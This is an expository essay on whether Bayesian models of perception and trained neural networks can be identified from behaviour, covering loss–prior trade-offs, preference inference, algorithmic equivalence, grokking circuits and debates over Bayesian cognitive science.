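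The second case gave a more encouraging result. Researchers had inferred from earlier experiments that people expect things to move slowly, which would explain why low-contrast patterns appear slower than they are. Acerbi and colleagues simulated an observer with such a prior at two levels of contrast, with twice as much sensory noise at the lower one. They recovered how steeply the prior falls with speed, even when they allowed the observer to be wrong about its own noise. Both results come from simulated observers and depend on the assumed starting values. But the speed experiment had two levels of sensory noise and the timing experiment had only one, and later work showed that this difference can be important.

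### How a loss function can imitate a prior

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, replaced case-by-case simulation with general proofs for tasks in which people estimate a single continuous quantity, such as the orientation of a bar. In their model, the nervous system converts the stimulus θ into a measurement

m = F(θ) + noise

where F is any smooth increasing function and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Where F is steep, a small change in the stimulus produces a large change in the measurement, so the observer can make fine distinctions. The Fisher information expresses this precision:

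J(θ) = F′(θ)²/σ²

where F′ is the slope of F. When the noise is small, estimates of θ have a standard deviation of about 1/√J. A standard deviation of 3 degrees therefore corresponds to a J of 1/9.

Experimenters can recover J without knowing the prior or the loss function. Suppose they show bars at 20 and 21 degrees many times and pair the answers at random. The fraction of pairs in which the 21-degree bar gets the larger answer depends on how much the measurements overlap. The prior and loss function change the answers but not their order, because a larger measurement still leads to a larger answer. If the fraction is 59%, or 9 points above chance, the formula that Hahn and colleagues prove gives a √J of about 0.33, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 degrees.

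The trouble starts with the other two components. Hahn and colleagues consider loss functions in which the cost of an error is its size raised to a power p. With p = 2 the best answer is the posterior mean, and with p = 1 it is the median. As p approaches zero, the best answer becomes the mode, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Larger values of p put more weight on avoiding big errors. For p = 2 and small noise, the average error is

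bias(θ) = (1/J) × (log prior)′ + (1/J)′

where the prime again means the rate of change with θ. The first term pulls answers towards more probable stimuli, and pulls harder where measurements are less precise. The second pushes answers away from regions of high precision. It arises because the posterior has a longer tail on the less precise side, which drags the mean in that direction. An experimenter who knows that p is 2 can measure J and the bias and solve the equation for the prior.

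For other exponents, the second term is multiplied by (p + 2)/4, with p counted as −1 for the MAP estimate. A larger exponent thus pushes answers further from the precise region, and a prior that favours the precise region can pull them back by the same amount. Hahn and colleagues prove that when the noise is small and has only one level, two observers with the same encoding are indistinguishable if

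prior₂ ∝ prior₁ × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Suppose that J is four times higher for vertical bars than for diagonal ones, which makes the smallest detectable difference in angle half as large at vertical. An observer with a flat prior and an exponent of 2 then gives the same answers as one with an exponent of 6 and a prior four times higher at vertical. At an orientation where 1/J is 9 and J falls by 3% per degree, the bias equation gives the first observer a bias of 0.27 degrees away from vertical. Raising the exponent to 6 doubles this bias to 0.54 degrees, but the second observer's prior also falls by 3% per degree, which shifts the answers 0.27 degrees back toward vertical.

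| Loss exponent the researcher assumes | Best answer under that loss | Prior at vertical, relative to diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (counts as −1) | Posterior mode | 0.35 |
| 1 | Posterior median | 0.71 |
| 2 | Posterior mean | 1 |
| 4 | | 2 |
| 6 | | 4 |
| 8 | | 8 |

All six rows describe the same behaviour. Depending on the assumed loss function, a researcher could report that this observer thinks vertical bars are rare, common, or as common as other orientations. In a simulation with 10,000 trials, Hahn and colleagues found that models with different exponents fitted about equally well, and that the fitted priors differed as the formula predicts. If J is the same for every stimulus, the prior is no longer ambiguous, because multiplying by a constant doesn't change its shape, but the loss function can remain unknown.

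### Adding noise levels

The remedy is to collect answers at several levels of sensory noise, for example by changing how long the stimulus stays on the screen. Hahn and colleagues prove that two small, different noise levels are enough to recover the encoding, the prior and the exponent for almost all models in their family. The experimenter doesn't need to know how large either noise level is.

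Using two noise levels works because of smaller corrections that the bias equation leaves out. Both terms in the equation grow in proportion to the noise variance, so their ratio stays the same, but the corrections grow faster. A slight adjustment to the fitted prior can absorb them at one noise level, but the same prior can usually fit the answers at both levels only if the exponent is correct.

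In simulations, 40,000 trials at a single level of sensory noise were sometimes not enough to recover the observer's prior, noise and goals. Using four noise levels instead of one often helped more than doubling the number of trials. Changing the stimulus by showing many small bars with scattered orientations also helped, but generally less than changing the sensory noise.

Hahn and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues, in which people reproduced the orientation of striped patches shown for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds. They fitted the encoding separately to each duration and found much the same shape each time, with higher precision near horizontal and vertical. The encoding also agreed with discrimination thresholds from a separate experiment. That agreement is good evidence that this part of the method works on people as well as on simulated observers.

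The prior and loss function were harder to recover. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the log-likelihoods of the best- and worst-fitting exponents generally differed by less than 5. With the same number of trials split between two durations, the difference could exceed 20 if the durations gave very different amounts of information. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, so a difference of 5 means that one model makes the data about 150 times more probable than the other, and a difference of 20 means nearly 500 million times.

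A large exponent, such as 8, and a nearly uniform prior best fit the full set of almost 10,000 trials. The experiment had presented orientations uniformly. A researcher who assumed squared error, as many do, would have inferred a prior that was too low at horizontal and vertical orientations.

### When extra noise levels do not help

Some models remain ambiguous however many noise levels are tested. A prior and an encoding drawn at random would almost never produce such a model, but a standard model of how people judge durations and other magnitudes is ambiguous in this way. It combines Weber's law, under which noise grows in proportion to the stimulus, with a lognormal prior, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

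On that scale the noise is constant, so the problem reduces to the bell-curve case that Manning and colleagues solved. The loss function now matters, however, because the observer's errors are in milliseconds and the posterior is lopsided in milliseconds. At a given noise level, changing the exponent or shifting the centre of the prior multiplies every estimate by a constant factor, and both factors change with the noise in the same way. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the natural-log scale, an observer that reports the posterior median and has a prior centred on 700 milliseconds will give the same answers, at every noise level, as one that reports the mean and has a prior centred on 686. So will an observer with an exponent of 8 and a prior centred on 609 milliseconds.

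Hahn and colleagues found this pattern in data from Remington and colleagues, whose participants reproduced time intervals. Models with different exponents fitted virtually equally well. Those data had only one noise level, so the researchers simulated a version with four, but they still could not recover the exponent. They then simulated people whose prior had two peaks because they had adapted to intervals clustered around two durations. With this prior and four noise levels, they could identify the correct exponent. Nobody has yet tried this with real participants, and it would work only if adapting to the intervals changed their prior without changing their loss function.

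The proofs assume small bell-curve noise, symmetrical losses and an encoding that keeps its shape as the noise changes, though simulations suggest that recovery can survive some departures from these conditions. Motor noise does not prevent recovery if it is symmetrical and constant in size. In Acerbi and colleagues' timing study, it grew with the interval, much as sensory noise does, which helps to explain why the two were so hard to separate. Above all, Hahn and colleagues assume that the observer is Bayesian. They recommend simulating answers from the fitted model and checking that the biases and variability resemble the real ones. A match would not settle the explicit-Bayes hypothesis, although a mismatch would count against the model.

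### Almost any sensible rule is Bayesian for some prior

Assuming that an observer is Bayesian is a surprisingly weak claim about its behaviour. The reason is a family of results called complete class theorems, which go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state the simplest version of the result: with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior.

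The lamp has two states, so each rule can be described by its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Choosing at random between two rules can give any pair of error rates on the straight line between theirs. The achievable pairs therefore form a convex region, and the admissible rules lie along its lower-left edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two kinds of error, and the rule at that point minimizes their weighted sum. If both errors are equally bad, those weights are the prior.

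For example, someone might say "high" whenever the reading is above 9 because 9 is their lucky number. The same rule is optimal for an observer who expects the high setting 73% of the time. The theorem does exclude some rules, such as saying "high" only for readings between 11 and 15. A person who follows that rule correctly reports 62% of the high settings, with a false-alarm rate of 30%. A person who uses a cut-off just above 11 has the same false-alarm rate but correctly reports more than 68%, so the 11-to-15 rule isn't optimal under any prior that gives both settings some probability.

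With infinitely many states, the result needs further conditions. If a length could be any number, using the measurement as the estimate is admissible under squared error, but this requires α = 1 in Manning and colleagues' formula, and therefore an infinitely wide prior. Wald's theorems make strong assumptions about compactness and continuity. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, describe the traditional link between admissibility and Bayes optimality as somewhat fragile, and restore it in general by allowing priors to contain infinitely small probabilities. These details matter less for behavioural experiments, which use a limited range of stimuli.

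*Computational psychiatry* acknowledges that one could take the theorem as permission to tell a Bayesian "just so" story about any choice, but argues that it also lets researchers describe each patient by the prior that would make the patient's behaviour optimal. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* raises the difficulty that unusual behaviour might come from sound inference with an unusual prior or from inference that has broken down, as in dementia, and a suitable prior and utility function can account for either. The fitted prior may still be a useful summary of a patient's choices, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the patient's brain contains it. The summary is also not unique. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* notes that several combinations of prior and cost function can reproduce the same decisions.

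### Separating goals from rationality

Inferring what people want from what they do is a closely related problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses someone's actions to infer a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, like a loss function with the sign reversed. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even if the person plans well, their behaviour determines the reward only up to a quantity that depends on the situation, roughly a bonus for entering a situation that the person has to give back on leaving it. Observing people in varied environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that, if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones even when some ambiguity remains.

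*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that variety is not enough to infer a person's preferences if the person may be irrational. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell whether someone who keeps missing trains wants to catch them and plans badly, or wants to miss them and plans well.

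Their basic theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour will do. Knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation therefore does not narrow down what the person might want. An assistant that tried to serve the person could go badly wrong. Whatever it did, there would be some reward function, consistent with the evidence, under which it fell short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

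A natural reply is that scientists always face countless explanations and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person values exactly the actions they take and greedily chooses them.
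- The person hates exactly the actions they take and always picks the worst option.

A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify hundreds of biases and their strengths, though this is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Any realistic account also has an opposite of almost the same length, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and plans in reverse. The results about short explanations assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

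They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning, and that these cannot come from observation alone. People presumably share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Hahn and colleagues' success fits this conclusion, because they can recover the loss function by assuming that the observer makes the best use of its information and that its losses belong to a narrow, symmetrical family. Without those assumptions, an arbitrary planner could reproduce the observer's behaviour however many noise levels were tested.

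*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that researchers can also learn how people turn rewards into actions by observing them on tasks where the reward is already known. It proposes using such tasks to train a model that infers rewards directly from behaviour. Researchers then don't have to assume how people plan, but they do have to assume that people plan in a similar way when the reward is unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) has a more modest goal for AI systems, which is to work out which actions remain possible in a new situation, given that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world.

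### What experimenters can control in a network

People come to an experiment with a lifetime of experience that the experimenter cannot remove. In the orientation data, the fitted prior matched the stimuli in the experiment, but the encoding matched the orientations found in everyday scenes. A few hours of an experiment may change a person's expectations while leaving their encoding mostly unchanged.

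With a small network, the experimenter can set how often each state occurs in training, how noisy the evidence is, and how training penalizes errors. The experimenter can also train a fresh copy with just one of these changed. Unlike a person, the network adds no motor noise to its responses, and as long as its weights stay fixed, it doesn't learn or tire between trials. The training settings give a definite prediction to test, though they don't guarantee that the network will behave like an observer with the intended prior.

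A network that outputs probabilities also reveals more than a person who presses one of two buttons. At a reading of 12, the three observers with a cut-off of 13.8 all answer "low", but they would give different probabilities that the switch is high. The observer with a prior of one in five would give 0.29, the one with a prior of one in three that overestimates the noise would give 0.39, and the one with equal priors that dislikes false alarms would give 0.62. The logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the reading. If the observer has the right averages for the two settings, the slope of the line shows how much noise it assumes in the meter, and the height of the line then shows its prior.

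An experimenter could then train a new copy of the network with the switch high half the time instead of one time in five. An ideal observer's log odds would be 1.39 higher at every reading, with the same slope. Experimenters can't run a comparable test on a commercial language model if they didn't choose its training text and can't retrain it from scratch. They can still vary the evidence in the prompt and start each trial afresh, but they have to infer the model's initial expectations from its answers, much as they would with a person.

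## Can different algorithms produce the same optimal behaviour?

Even a complete record of a network's predictions might not identify its algorithm, because very different procedures can compute the same optimum. Suppose someone picks a coin whose bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an observer predicts each toss after seeing the earlier ones. After h heads in n tosses, the posterior for a bias q is proportional to qʰ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʰ. The average of q over this posterior is the posterior predictive:

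p(heads) = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

After 7 heads in 10 tosses, this is 8/12, or 0.667. At least four algorithms give that number:

- A counter stores h and n and applies the formula.
- A belief updater stores a weight for each of, say, a thousand evenly spaced biases. After a head it multiplies each weight by the corresponding bias, and after a tail by one minus the bias. It then rescales the weights and predicts the weighted average of the biases.
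- An error corrector stores only its current prediction and n. It starts at 0.5, and after each toss it closes a fraction 1/(n + 3) of the gap between its prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Here n is the number of tosses before the new one. After 6 heads in 9 it predicts 0.636, and a tenth toss that lands heads closes a twelfth of the gap to 1, which gives 0.667.
- A lookup table lists an answer for each of the 2,047 possible histories of up to ten tosses.

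The belief updater clearly applies Bayes' rule. It is less clear whether the counter fits the explicit-Bayes hypothesis, because h and n are enough to reconstruct the whole posterior, and in this task Bayes' rule only requires adding one to a count. The table applies no rule when it answers, although whoever filled it in may have applied one.

Some of these algorithms fail on longer sequences. The table has no entry for an eleventh toss. A belief updater that considers only eleven biases, spaced 0.1 apart, also gives 0.667 after 7 heads in 10 tosses. After 640 heads in 1,000, however, it gives 0.601 instead of 0.640, because it has put nearly all its weight on a bias of 0.6. An error corrector whose step size stops shrinking at 1/12 is correct for every sequence of up to ten tosses, but if ten tails follow the 7 heads in 10, it predicts 0.279 instead of 0.364. An exact counter and an exact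 error corrector make the same predictions for sequences of any length.

Reading the internal states may not distinguish those two algorithms either, so changing the states is more informative. The error corrector never counts heads, but the number of heads, h, equals p(n + 2) − 1, where p is its current prediction, so a probe could recover h from its state without error.

| Algorithm | What it stores after 7 heads in 10 | A researcher's intervention | Effect |
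|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 7 and 10 | Change 10 tosses to 20 | The prediction falls at once to 0.364 |
| Error corrector | 0.667 and 10 | Change 10 tosses to 20 | The prediction stays at 0.667, but another head raises it to 0.681 instead of 0.692 |
| Belief updater | A weight for each bias | Remove all weight above 0.5 | The prediction falls below 0.5 and never exceeds 0.5 again, however many heads follow |
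| Lookup table | The ten tosses in order | Change one entry | The answer changes for one history only |

### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

Edward Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, studied the problem for machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves such a machine to a new state, and the state determines the output. For example, a button that turns a light on and off could use a mechanism with two states, or one that counts presses in cycles of four and turns the light on after the first and third. Both mechanisms respond identically to every sequence of presses, so pressing the button can't show which one is inside.

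Moore showed that merging the states no experiment can separate produces a smallest equivalent machine, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Experiments can identify at most this smallest machine, and only with some prior knowledge, because for any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently later. A finite experiment is enough if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states, that none of them are redundant, and that the machine can get from any state to any other.

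Psychologists met a similar difficulty in the 1970s, when they disagreed about mental images. Some thought that the mind stores visual information in a form like a picture. Others thought that it stores abstract propositions, roughly a list of facts about what the picture contains. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, proved that wide classes of such theories make identical predictions about behaviour. The proof describes a theory by three operations: E encodes the stimulus as an internal representation, T transforms the representation, and D turns it into a response. If a function f translates every internal state of one theory into a state of its rival, and f⁻¹ translates it back without loss, then the rival can use the operations

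E\* = f E, T\* = f T f⁻¹, D\* = D f⁻¹

applied from right to left. At each step the rival translates its state into the other theory's format, does what the other theory would do, and translates the result back.

This sounds like cheating, but the roundabout procedure often simplifies into something natural. For the coin, let f convert the counter's state (h, n) into (p, n), where p is the prediction. To process a new toss x, the rival recovers h from p, adds x, adds one to n and converts back:

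(p(n + 2) + x)/(n + 3) = p + (x − p)/(n + 3)

This is the error corrector's rule, which makes no mention of the number of heads.

Anderson's example was an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. Under a picture theory, people might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotate the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. Under a propositional theory, they might store a list of the letter's lines, lengths and angles, and change one number, its orientation, in equally small steps. Either way, a larger tilt takes more steps. The general proof also covers reaction times, as long as each step of the mimic can take the same time as the step it copies.

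Anderson still thought theories of the mind could be tested. A fully specified model can fail, and its failure refutes every model equivalent to it. Parsimony and efficiency may also favour one representation over another. Physiological evidence could in principle show which is correct, although Anderson thought the evidence available at the time was much too indirect. This objection is weaker for a trained network, because researchers can record and alter every activation.

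Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One objection was that the proof assumes an invertible function between the states of rival theories. Without such a function the proof doesn't apply, but the theories may still behave alike. For example, the coin's lookup table keeps the order of the tosses and the counter discards it, so the table's state can't be recovered from the counter's. The two still make the same predictions, as Moore's analysis would suggest.

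### Serial and parallel processing

A third case concerns whether people process several items one at a time or all at once. In 1966 Saul Sternberg found that the time people take to search a list in short-term memory rises linearly with the list's length, and argued that they check one item after another. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that this linear rise rules out parallel systems that work on each item equally fast however many there are, because their total time rises more and more slowly as the list grows. The linear rise doesn't rule out parallel systems with limited capacity.

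Suppose a serial system takes 40 milliseconds per item on average, and an item in progress is equally likely to finish at any moment. Five items then take 200 milliseconds on average. A parallel system could work on all five at once, each at a fifth of the speed, and share its capacity among the remaining items whenever one finishes. Some item would then finish every 40 milliseconds on average, so five items would again take 200 milliseconds on average, with the same spread of times from trial to trial.

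Townsend mainly complained that psychologists kept drawing conclusions from straight lines when better tests existed. In one test, researchers slow two parts of a task separately and then together. If the parts take 300 and 400 milliseconds and run in sequence, slowing each by 150 adds 300 to the total. If they run in parallel and the person must finish both, the total is the longer of the two times. Slowing the shorter part then adds 50 milliseconds, slowing the longer one adds 150, and slowing both also adds 150.

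In another test, every item on the screen is a target and the person responds on finding one. Adding targets doesn't change how quickly a standard serial system responds, but it speeds up many parallel ones. This test can't distinguish the capacity-sharing system above from a serial one, because the first item it finishes takes 40 milliseconds on average, however many items there are. Interrupting the system could still distinguish them, since a parallel system can leave several items partly processed, while a strictly serial one leaves at most one.

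Two decades later, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still described the two kinds of system as "shockingly hard to tell apart". They recommended considering three other properties together: when the system stops, whether the items affect one another, and how its capacity changes with load. Timing helps little with transformers, because they pass every token through the same layers whether the prediction is easy or hard.

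### Why training produces a match

For trained networks there is a further reason to expect different algorithms to agree. Let c be the history a network has seen, p(y | c) the posterior predictive for the next observation y, and q(y | c) the probability the network gives it. The training penalty, −log q, averages −Σ p log q over the possible continuations of c. The posterior predictive would itself incur −Σ p log p. The network's extra penalty is therefore

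−Σ p log q + Σ p log p = Σ p log(p/q)

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For natural logarithms, log x is never greater than x − 1, and the two are equal only when x = 1. Substituting q/p for x gives

Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

where the sums run over observations that can occur. The extra penalty is this first sum with its sign reversed, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p everywhere. Since this holds for every history, the posterior predictive also has the lowest average penalty across histories.

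The proof concerns only the network's outputs, so training does not directly favour one algorithm over another that gives the same outputs. Histories that never occur in training also have no effect on the result, which is why training on ten-toss sequences could still produce the error corrector with a minimum step of 1/12. Even on histories that do occur, small errors increase the penalty only slightly. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, an observer that predicts the raw frequency of 0.700 has an average penalty of 0.922 bits, compared with 0.918 for the best prediction.

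How far a match favours one algorithm over another depends on a likelihood ratio:

odds after the match = odds before × p(match | algorithm A) / p(match | algorithm B)

Suppose a trained network has a 0.95 probability of matching the optimum if it is a belief updater, and a 0.90 probability if it is an error corrector. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, a match raises the probability that the network is a belief updater only from 0.50 to 0.51. If an error corrector had just a 0.01 probability of matching, a match would raise that probability to 0.99.

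Agarwal and colleagues argue that a close match to the ideal observer, combined with this training objective, is strong evidence for "Bayesian computation". Their argument is reasonable as a claim about the function the network computes, but the objective makes the match weaker evidence about which algorithm computes it. A test is more informative when the candidate algorithms would produce different results, for example on sequences longer than any in training.

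### What a match rules out and what it requires

A match does exclude any algorithm that discards information needed for optimal predictions. An observer that stores only the last five tosses can't distinguish 7 heads in 10 from 4 heads in 10 if the last five tosses are the same, but the correct predictions are 0.667 and 0.417. An observer that stores only its current prediction also fails, though less obviously, because it can't distinguish having seen no tosses from having seen one head and one tail. Its prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but the next head should raise it to 0.667 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

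More generally, if two histories could require different predictions after the same later observations, an optimal system must keep information that distinguishes them. Otherwise, it would make the same predictions in both cases. In the coin example, if the sequence may continue, the system must distinguish all 66 combinations of the number of heads and the number of tosses that are possible in up to ten tosses, but it need not distinguish the 120 orders in which 7 heads can fall in 10 tosses.

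This requirement constrains the information but not its format. The counter meets it by storing two numbers, the belief updater by storing a thousand, and the lookup table by storing every toss. The requirement is also weak for transformers, because they keep a vector for every earlier position. A transformer could leave the tosses stored at those positions and recount them for each prediction, so the vector at the latest position need not contain a running posterior. A network that must pass everything forward through one fixed-size state cannot recount the tosses this way.

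### Two ways to add on a clock

This ambiguity also occurs in trained networks. Researchers have described two circuits for predicting Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and have proposed both gradient descent and ridge regression as accounts of how transformers fit a line to examples. The standard test case is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The optimal prediction here gives the correct sum a probability of 1.

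Small transformers trained on this task often learn the training examples quickly but start to get new sums right only much later, which researchers call grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the successful networks place numbers around circles and turn addition into rotation. They supported this account by examining activations and weights, and by ablating the wave patterns that the network should need if the account is correct.

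The change was less sudden inside the network, where the rotation mechanism grew gradually while memorized answers were still present. Training later removed those answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from memorization obscured the general algorithm until then. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes memorizing and generalizing circuits as two routes to the same training answers. For a while, then, one network contains both something like the coin's lookup table and a rule that works on new examples.

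In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can find two different general rules. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight.

The "clock" algorithm adds 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour dial by placing 8 at 240 degrees and 6 at 180 degrees. The angles sum to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To add angles stored as coordinates, the network must multiply quantities derived from the two numbers, and attention can do this multiplication.

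The "pizza" algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 8 and 6, this point is in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 420. This needs only averaging and an operation like taking an absolute value, which feed-forward blocks do easily. Its weakness is that all pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the dial have the same midpoint, the centre. For example, 8 and 2 have the same midpoint as 9 and 3, even though their sums differ.

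If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on one of the network's circles, the scores for a possible answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the correct sum, but the pizza score also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the dial, the correct answer to 8 + 6 scores 1 under the clock formula and 0.87 under the pizza formula. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

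Zhong and colleagues compared one network of each kind on two measures, distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the score for the correct answer depends almost entirely on the difference between the two numbers, and higher if that difference matters less. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in the internal vectors for the two numbers. The clock's multiplication makes these responses differ, while the pizza's averaging makes them alike.

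| Measurement | Ordinary attention ("clock") | Constant attention ("pizza") |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 100% | 91% |

When the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who tried only the clock formula might have considered 75% a reasonable fit. Distance irrelevance is calculated from the network's output scores alone, so anyone who records those scores as well as the final answer can detect part of the difference without looking inside the network.

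Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention continuously and found a fairly sharp change from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, at a point that depended on the network's width. Some networks may use a mixture of the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in circles, and the researchers left the others largely unexplained.

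Later work has disputed whether these are two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues had run the feed-forward block on every possible input, which showed what it computes but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained the block's angle-doubling in pizza networks as numerical integration, in which many neurons together approximate the area under a curve. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that the original clock and pizza models both implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which determines a number from several pieces of partial information about it. At that level of description, the two networks run the same algorithm, though they differ in detail.

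In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined groups of its neurons together. The inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, as expected for the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock algorithm as originally described is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors first, formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead.

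The earlier measurements still show that the two networks differ in how their scores respond to distance and to small changes in each number, but they may not show that the networks run different algorithms. Under the definition from Geiger and colleagues, that depends on which variables and operations a researcher includes in the proposed algorithm. A description in terms of combined partial information applies to both networks, while one that specifies how attention handles each pair of numbers may not.

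Results from small networks may also be a poor guide to how a language model does the same task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta that can answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model reuses its machinery for ordinary decimal addition and has no separate clock for months, weekdays or hours. That machinery consists of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

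## Can behaviour alone show that people compute with Bayes' rule?

Researchers can record and alter every activation in a network that does clock arithmetic, but they can't do this with a person, so psychologists have had to argue about the mind's algorithms mostly from behaviour. Bayesian models often fit people's judgements of speed, direction of motion, the length of an interval or the position of a hidden target. Critics and defenders of these models have disagreed for years about what a good fit shows.

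### Objections to Bayesian models, and the replies

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love objected that many Bayesian models leave out the mechanism. The modeller defines a problem, works out its best solution and shows that people's answers resemble it. According to Zednik and Jäkel's summary of the complaint in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, such a model describes behaviour at Marr's computational level but doesn't explain what produces it.

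Jones and Love also thought that Bayes' rule contributes little by itself. On a logarithmic scale it is only addition, which they compared to counting votes. In the lamp task, a prior of one in five gives "high" −1.39 votes at the start, and a reading of 12 adds 0.50. The total, −0.89, is the log odds for the posterior of 0.29. Most of a model's predictions therefore depend on which hypotheses the modeller includes and how many votes each one starts with. If nothing is known about the mechanism, little constrains those choices.

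Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget (2012) gave the best-known defence of Bayesian models in *How the Bayesians got their beliefs*. They explained that most of these models are claims about the problem people solve, and that an algorithm that approximates Bayesian inference doesn't have to contain anything intrinsically Bayesian. The defence works, but if the models were never about the algorithm, their success can't support the explicit-Bayes hypothesis. Colombo and Series took a similar view of neuroscience, regarding Bayesian models as useful tools for predicting and organizing observations about perception, but not yet as explanations of mechanism.

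Griffiths and colleagues were answering Bowers and Davis (2012), who had called many Bayesian models "just-so stories" because researchers can adjust the prior, likelihood or loss function after seeing the data. In the size–weight illusion, for example, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. Large things are usually heavier than small ones, so a prior based on experience should make the larger object feel heavier, and some researchers called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". Peters, Ma and Shams (2016) then reproduced it with a different Bayesian model, in which people also infer how dense the objects are. The researchers went on to confirm another prediction of this model, which distinguishes it from a just-so story, even though the change of model could be taken as evidence that no result will ever count against the Bayesian approach.

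Modellers have similar freedom in choosing a loss function. Bayesian models of perception and action very often assume that the cost of an error grows with its square. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) estimated people's actual costs in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* and found that this assumption never gave the best description. The simulated observers with different loss exponents showed that a prior inferred with the wrong loss function can be badly wrong.

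*A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* quotes Griffiths and colleagues' reply that "models are falsifiable, but frameworks are typically not". For example, one specific model of the size–weight illusion failed. The distinction is fair, but it helps only when researchers commit to a prior and a loss function in advance or measure them separately.

Rahnev and Denison (2018) made a more empirical objection in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*. They reviewed eight classes of departures from optimal behaviour, including badly placed cut-offs, poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and incorrect weighting of cues. They recommended that researchers stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models of what observers do.

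A formula from Grether (1980) gives one way to measure such departures:

log odds reported = α × log likelihood ratio + β × log prior odds

Bayes' rule requires α and β to equal 1, but both tend to be below 1 in experiments that give people all the relevant probabilities. Suppose someone doing the lamp task has an α of 0.6 and a β of 1. With a prior of one in five, a reading of 15 should give a posterior of 0.65, but this person would report 0.45 and answer "low". They combine the right quantities in the right direction but with the wrong weights, so their answers are not optimal and, on a strict reading, they are not applying Bayes' rule. However, someone who applied the rule correctly but overestimated the meter's noise would give the same answers.

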